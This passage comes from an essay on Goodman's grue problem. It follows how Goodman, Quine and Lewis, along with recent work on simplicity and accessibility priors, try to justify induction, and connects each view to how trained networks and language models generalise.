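Goodman's own explanation of the difference, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was historical. People have made many predictions with "green" and practically none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. Translation doesn't affect this, because entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out. Goodman is plainly right about past use, but his other premise, that we should keep using the better entrenched terms, describes how careful people reason and doesn't prove that they'll be right. Ebtekar and colleagues show by counting that past success can't prove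 it either, because however many problems we have solved, each possible answer to the next one occurs in the same number of possible continuations. A network that starts from random weights has no history of predictions to draw on, though a pretrained language model arguably does, through the text it learned from.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that animals have innate standards of similarity, and that natural selection favoured the standards that led to successful predictions. Both premises are plausible, but a creature that sorted stones by grue would do equally well until 2030, so the argument also needs the premise that standards which worked in the past will keep working. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures that each compute one function on the 19 numbers and survive a day only if they answer that day's input correctly. If every function is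 equally common at the start, only one in 19 survivors gets the next new input right, however many days they have survived. Selection can't produce a useful bias in a population that has none, though it can preserve one that already exists. Quine accepted that his account used induction to explain induction, because he wanted a scientific explanation rather than a foundation for induction.

David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), denied that the two vocabularies are on a par. He held that some properties reflect real resemblances between things, whatever language people speak, and that green is more natural in this sense than grue. Even if he is right, we still need to assume that patterns in natural properties tend to continue. A learning machine also needs inputs that correspond to natural properties, and whether it gets them depends on its engineers.

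Aaronson and colleagues start from the premise that experience comes in distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. They add the two assumptions of their theorem: a preference for sparse rules, which favours "green" over "grue", and a stable distribution of the features in use.

The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise. A program could leave red-corner photos alone but, whenever the corner is yellow, replace each cat with a dog and each dog with a cat. A network trained on the program's red-corner photos would be identical to the original network, and it would get every converted yellow-corner photo wrong. In practice, the camera breaks Goodman's symmetry because it records the animal in the same way whatever the colour of the corner. We can check this by examining cameras, so it works well as part of an explanation of why the network succeeds. It is weaker as a justification,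 because "cameras will go on working this way" is itself a prediction with grue-like rivals.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to do without a privileged language. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which measures how short a description can be for someone who already has certain information. "Text of *Hamlet*" is enough for a reader who owns the play. Someone who knows how cameras work needs few extra bits to describe a rule that ignores the corner, but many to describe a fault that swaps cats and dogs. They prove that an ideal learner with this preference does worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor already contains information about the data. No computer can run this learner, and they say there is only preliminary evidence that leading AI systems approximate it. Their approach also doesn't settle the dispute with a grue-speaker, who could start from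 different information, apply the same preference and expect blue emeralds in 2030.
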